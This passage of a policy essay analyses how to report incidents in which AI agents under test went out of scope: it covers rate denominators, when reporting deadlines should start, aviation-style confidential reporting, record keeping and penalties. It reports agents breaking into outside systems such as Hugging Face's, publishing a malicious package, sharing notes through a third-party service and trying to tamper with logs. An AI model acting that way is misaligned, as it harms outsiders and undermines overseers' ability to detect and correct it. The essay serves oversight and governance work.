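The agents also had different opportunities. AISI gave all of its agents open internet access and a hard task, sometimes with a faulty prompt. Anthropic's total covers runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, but in many of them it may have had no reason to try.

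The overall rate also depends on which models are tested. In AISI's test, 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 went out of scope (21%), compared with 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) and none of the 44 with the other five models. If AISI had run Mythos 5 half as often, the overall rate would probably have fallen by about a third, to 5.5%. The result for the other five models doesn't show that they were safe, since by the rule of three, zero in 44 runs is compatible with a rate of up to about 7%.

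AISI combined automated scanning of all 122 runs with expert reading. Anthropic had too many records to do the same, so it relied on an AI agent's search, which missed the set containing its fourth incident.

The denominator can also change after the event. Seven bad runs in the 481 million records of Anthropic's wider search is one in 69 million, compared with one in 23,500 in July. The apparent rate fell by a factor of nearly 3,000, although the models' behavior had not changed. Many of the added records came from tests unrelated to hacking or were logs of agents working under other agents. Anthropic did not present the lower figure as a rate, but a company could do so to look safe.

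To make rates meaningful, a monthly report would need to give, for each model version:

- the number of runs and the hours that agents worked
- what the agents could reach, and which filters were on
- the type of task, and whether it had a permitted solution
- the number of runs with out-of-scope actions, and how many such actions there were
- how the tester searched the records, and how well the search works

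The number of hours an agent works matters because an agent that works all day has much more chance to cause trouble than one that works for ten minutes. Testers can estimate what share of violations a search finds by planting fake ones in the records. If a search finds 60 of 100 planted violations and six real ones, the best estimate is about ten real violations in total. This assumes real violations are as easy to find as planted ones, which may be optimistic.

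Each incident report should also say when the event began. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue, covers the malicious package that Mythos 5 published. Anthropic had not said when this happened, so the editors had to use the date of its announcement, 30 July. Researchers who use such dates to study whether incidents are becoming more common would partly be measuring when companies made announcements.

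### When the clock should start

The start of a reporting deadline can matter more than its length. Suppose a tester has five days to report, as US companies do after a serious crash involving a self-driving car. The five days could run from the event itself, from the first internal alert, or from the day the tester discovered that its models had acted against outsiders:

| Incident | Due, counting from the event | Due, counting from the first alert | Due, counting from discovery | Public disclosure |
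|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | 16 July | 2 July | 25 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, earliest of the first three | Between 6 April and 5 May | 28 July | 29 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | By 5 February | No earlier alert known | August or early September | September |
| AISI | 30 July | 2 August | 2 August | 4 August |

A reporting deadline that runs from the event would often be impossible to meet. It would have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face four days before OpenAI knew about it. Measuring from the event is more useful for showing how long a tester took to notice. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack, AISI took three, and Anthropic took at least 85 for its earliest April case.

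Under the alert clock, OpenAI would have submitted a report nine days before the attack on Hugging Face began. It could have reported that agents were exchanging notes through a shared service and using it to reach other parts of the network. A regulator might then have asked why the run was continuing. The regulator might also have taken no action, which is roughly how OpenAI's own responders handled it.

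A reporting deadline that starts at discovery is the easiest to comply with, but it rewards weak monitoring. If two testers' agents break into the same company, a tester that watches its runs live and notices within an hour must report to the regulator that week. A tester that never checks its records has nothing to report and also saves the cost of monitoring. Anthropic's fourth incident went unnoticed for at least six months, and under this kind of deadline a report would not have been overdue during that time.

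A duty to monitor would remove much of this advantage. An alert could start the reporting deadline unless staff ruled it out within a day, so ordinary false alarms would not produce reports. OpenAI now has a stricter internal rule for pausing work. It expects on-call teams to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. A regulator could use planted violations to check that testers had not made their monitors less sensitive.

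Testers should also have to search their records regularly, because live monitors miss some incidents. This need not take much work, since Anthropic found its first three incidents within about a day of starting to look. If it had had to search every run within 30 days, it would probably have found the January incident by early March. All four incidents involved test environments that came from the same contractor and were online by mistake, so finding the first one might well have prevented the three that Anthropic dates to April and later.

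*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests reporting deadlines ranging from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the most benign. SAFE would give members four business days to make a confidential report. If that period ran from discovery, OpenAI's report would have been due on 24 July, Anthropic's first on 30 July and AISI's on 3 August.

Short deadlines do make mistakes more likely. Anthropic later said that it should not have made such strong claims in July about what Claude believed, and that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the analysis. A first report should therefore stick to what the agents did and leave explanations for later. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the European Commission already takes roughly this approach, asking at first only for the likely cause and requiring the definitive cause in the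 final report.

### What aviation's confidential reports can teach

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the industry had no good system for warning pilots at other airlines.

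The US set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to fill this gap. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names, looks for patterns and publishes the lessons. If a pilot breaks a rule by mistake and files a report within ten days, the FAA will generally waive the penalty, but the waiver does not cover accidents or crimes.

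In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, describes using the system. He had entered restricted airspace believing a controller had cleared him, because another transmission had drowned out part of the controller's message. Nothing bad happened, so without his report people might never have learned that the wording was easy to mishear.

The evidence that the system works is good but indirect. People have filed about two million reports, which suggests that they trust NASA with information they could have kept to themselves. It is much harder to show how many crashes the reports have prevented, because flying also became safer for many other reasons over the same period. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports about a problem doesn't measure how common it is. A confidential system would therefore do little to solve the denominator problem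 in AI tests.

The EU uses both voluntary and compulsory incident reporting in aviation. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, points out that the EU rules require identifying details to be removed and protect people who report honest mistakes. The paper takes this as evidence that the law can require people to report incidents without punishing those who do.

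Aviation's approach would be harder to copy in AI testing. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so readers could often guess which company an anonymous report came from. Waiving a pilot's penalty encourages one person to be honest, but waiving a developer's penalty could excuse a large company that saved money on monitoring. A reader replying to Accascina doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after the summer's incidents, and added that air traffic controllers can see a stray aircraft without anyone's report, while an AI regulator has no similar way to spot incidents.

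Engineers and evaluators who notice a problem are probably better candidates for protection. California already has a confidential channel they could use. On its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, Cal OES invites critical safety incident reports from the public as well as developers. A similar channel for near misses, with protection for employees who report them, would be fairly close to the aviation system.

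SAFE is inspired by NASA's system but lacks two of its main features. Axios reports that it has no formal legal protection for companies that disclose damaging details. The alliance is relying instead on security teams' habit of sharing information, and an Nvidia security executive says there has been "very little pushback". That may change when a disclosure could lose a company a lot of money. SAFE also has no public body like NASA to run it. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) promises independent governance that no single vendor controls, but Accascina objects that governments would only be observers and that the draft gives no role to any international public institution.

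A 2026 case is a strong argument for public disclosure. Anthropic began searching its records because OpenAI had announced its own incident two days earlier. If OpenAI had reported only to a confidential exchange, Anthropic might have kept running tests in environments mistakenly connected to the internet.

The two approaches can cover different events. Near misses inside a sandbox could stay confidential, and the regulator could publish the lessons. When an agent reaches an outsider, the tester should tell the regulator within days and publish a factual account within about a month. SAFE's draft has a similar 30-day step, but only "when appropriate".

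### Victims, transcripts and security details

A tester should first notify the people whose systems its agent has attacked, because they can change passwords and remove malicious files while the tester is still writing its report. SAFE would have members notify affected organisations as soon as possible. It would also give them 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of data, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

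Testers shouldn't wait to report an incident until they are sure what happened. OpenAI had not yet established a link to the breach when it contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about login credentials it had found among its agents' files. Hugging Face replied that it had replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, which helped both companies realise they were investigating the same attack. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by then.

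Anthropic identified its first three incidents on a Friday and waited until Monday to notify the victims. That is a long delay if someone else might find the same weakness. Anthropic also had trouble reaching one of the three organisations. In such a case, the tester could pass the details to a national cybersecurity agency, which may have a better contact.

Every later step depends on the tester having kept its records. Anthropic discovered its January incident in August only because it still had the transcripts and was assembling them for METR. If it had deleted them after six months, as a rule might allow, the incident might never have been found. Under SAFE's draft, members would preserve prompts, the agent's actions, its permissions and the credentials it used. An Nvidia executive compared the software that runs an agent to an aircraft's flight recorder. The software can serve that purpose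 only if the agent can't edit the recording. Wijk and colleagues found OpenAI's agents trying to tamper with logs, so the tester should copy records, as the agent works, to storage the agent can't reach.

Companies have a reason to keep fewer records than this. A newsletter from TinyFish notes that a victim's lawyers could demand the same records in court, because SAFE's draft leaves everyone's legal rights intact. A voluntary scheme can do little about that, but a legal duty could make it an offence to discard the records.

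Some details should stay out of public reports, at least for a while. OpenAI privately told the maker of the shared service about one flaw on 6 July, so that the maker could fix it before attackers learned of it. But a company may call something a security risk when it is merely embarrassing. Accascina would make exceptions to publication narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time, and would not let the company decide alone what to withhold.

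The independent report on OpenAI's incident is a useful precedent. It opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the investigators' conclusions. Readers can't check what was removed, but they have the investigators' assessment of whether it matters, and don't have to rely on OpenAI's.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends that standardised reports avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough that each contains enough reports. This would suit public statistics, but it would be a poor rule for reports to the regulator, because the unusual detail is often the important one, as it was when Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian.

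### Penalties for leaving things out

The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million, less than a day's revenue for any developer subject to the law's heaviest duties. A fine of that size would hardly deter a company from hiding something that might drive away customers. Losing permission to test with filters off would probably matter more, as it did when Cruise lost its permits.

The penalty for concealing an incident should be clearly larger than any penalty for the incident itself. Otherwise a company that has made a mistake may do better by keeping quiet. Testers should also be able to correct honest errors in their reports without punishment if they do so promptly, or they will delay their first reports until lawyers have approved them.

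Regulators can make omissions riskier by putting specific questions on the reporting form instead of requesting a short account in the tester's own words. They could ask whether any agent contacted an outside person or system, whether the run continued after an alert, and whether any agent changed or deleted a record. A company that wanted to hide one of these facts would have to give a false answer, which is easier to punish than an incomplete account.

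### Reporting proposals from 2025 and 2026

Several proposals from before the 2026 incidents assumed that the danger would come after release. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argued for a compulsory system to protect national security, but only for deployed models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended adverse event reporting, drawing on how governments monitor products in use, such as medical devices. Neither proposal fits a research prototype that is never released.

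*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examined nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. In its framework, designers choose how far a risk must have materialised before it is reported, who reports it, whether reporters are anonymous and what happens after a report. A legislature could apply this framework to testing by choosing to include near misses that occur during tests.

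A US House bill introduced on 25 June 2026, two days before the alert at OpenAI, would require frontier developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Those reports would help a regulator decide which tests need close supervision. But even if a regulator knows that a model can break into networks, it still needs to be told when the model does so.

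Others are working on common formats. The OECD's *When it comes to AI incidents* says two standards bodies, ETSI and ISO, are considering building on the OECD's reporting framework. It also warns that the framework lacks information that security specialists need, which is a serious gap for incidents like those of 2026. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* introduces FLARE-AI, an open-source system meant mainly to help independent researchers send flaw reports to the right people. Outside researchers rarely see a developer's internal tests, so FLARE-AI would probably add little to the reporting of incidents in those tests.

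*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) gives criteria for judging whether a country's reporting system does more than provide an online form. They include whether the rules explicitly cover near misses and whether officials have published records of handling specific incidents since 2024. California has a portal and a legal duty to report, but the duty covers few near misses and the reports are confidential.

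GovAI puts more weight on what happens after a report arrives, arguing that current systems don't reliably lead to an independent investigation or to changes across the industry. METR has also called for independent investigations into root causes. This seems right, because a company's first account may be wrong even when it is honest. The OpenAI investigators had six days on the premises and a scope that OpenAI had agreed to. A regulator with the power to order an investigation could have given them more time and widened the scope to include the warnings in May and June.
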